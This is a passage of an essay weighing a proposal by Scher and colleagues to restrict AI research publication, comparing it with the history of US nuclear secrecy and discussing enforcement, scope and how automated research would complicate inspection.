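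The history of nuclear secrecy is discouraging. In 1979 the US Department of Energy went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article that guessed at how a hydrogen bomb works. A judge blocked the article at first, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, the lawsuit drew attention to the article and seemed to confirm some of its guesses. A student then found a detailed weapons report, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. AI research would be harder to keep secret, because far more people do it and many of its early experiments need only a few chips.

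Officials would also have trouble deciding what to ban. Training models on human ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, to make models do what people wanted, but it made them much more useful too. A strict ban might have stopped that research, while a lenient one would let through much of the work that Scher and colleagues fear.

Many scientists would object to the ban even if it worked, because it would let governments decide which questions people may study and interrogate researchers about their work. Scher and colleagues answer that the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research, and that they would keep the ban as narrow as possible. But weapons design was always a small field with few civil uses, whereas the methods behind general AI models are also used in medicine, translation and ordinary software. Scher and colleagues concede that the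 ban might have to be "somewhat broad within AI". Whether a ban that broad is justified depends mostly on how likely one thinks further research is to end in catastrophe, which they consider far more likely than many others in their field do.

Automated research would weaken the plan in a more practical way. Inspectors can keep a list of ten thousand researchers, interview them and notice when a hundred of them move to the same remote town. They could not do this with copies of a model, so they would have to look for the chips the copies run on.
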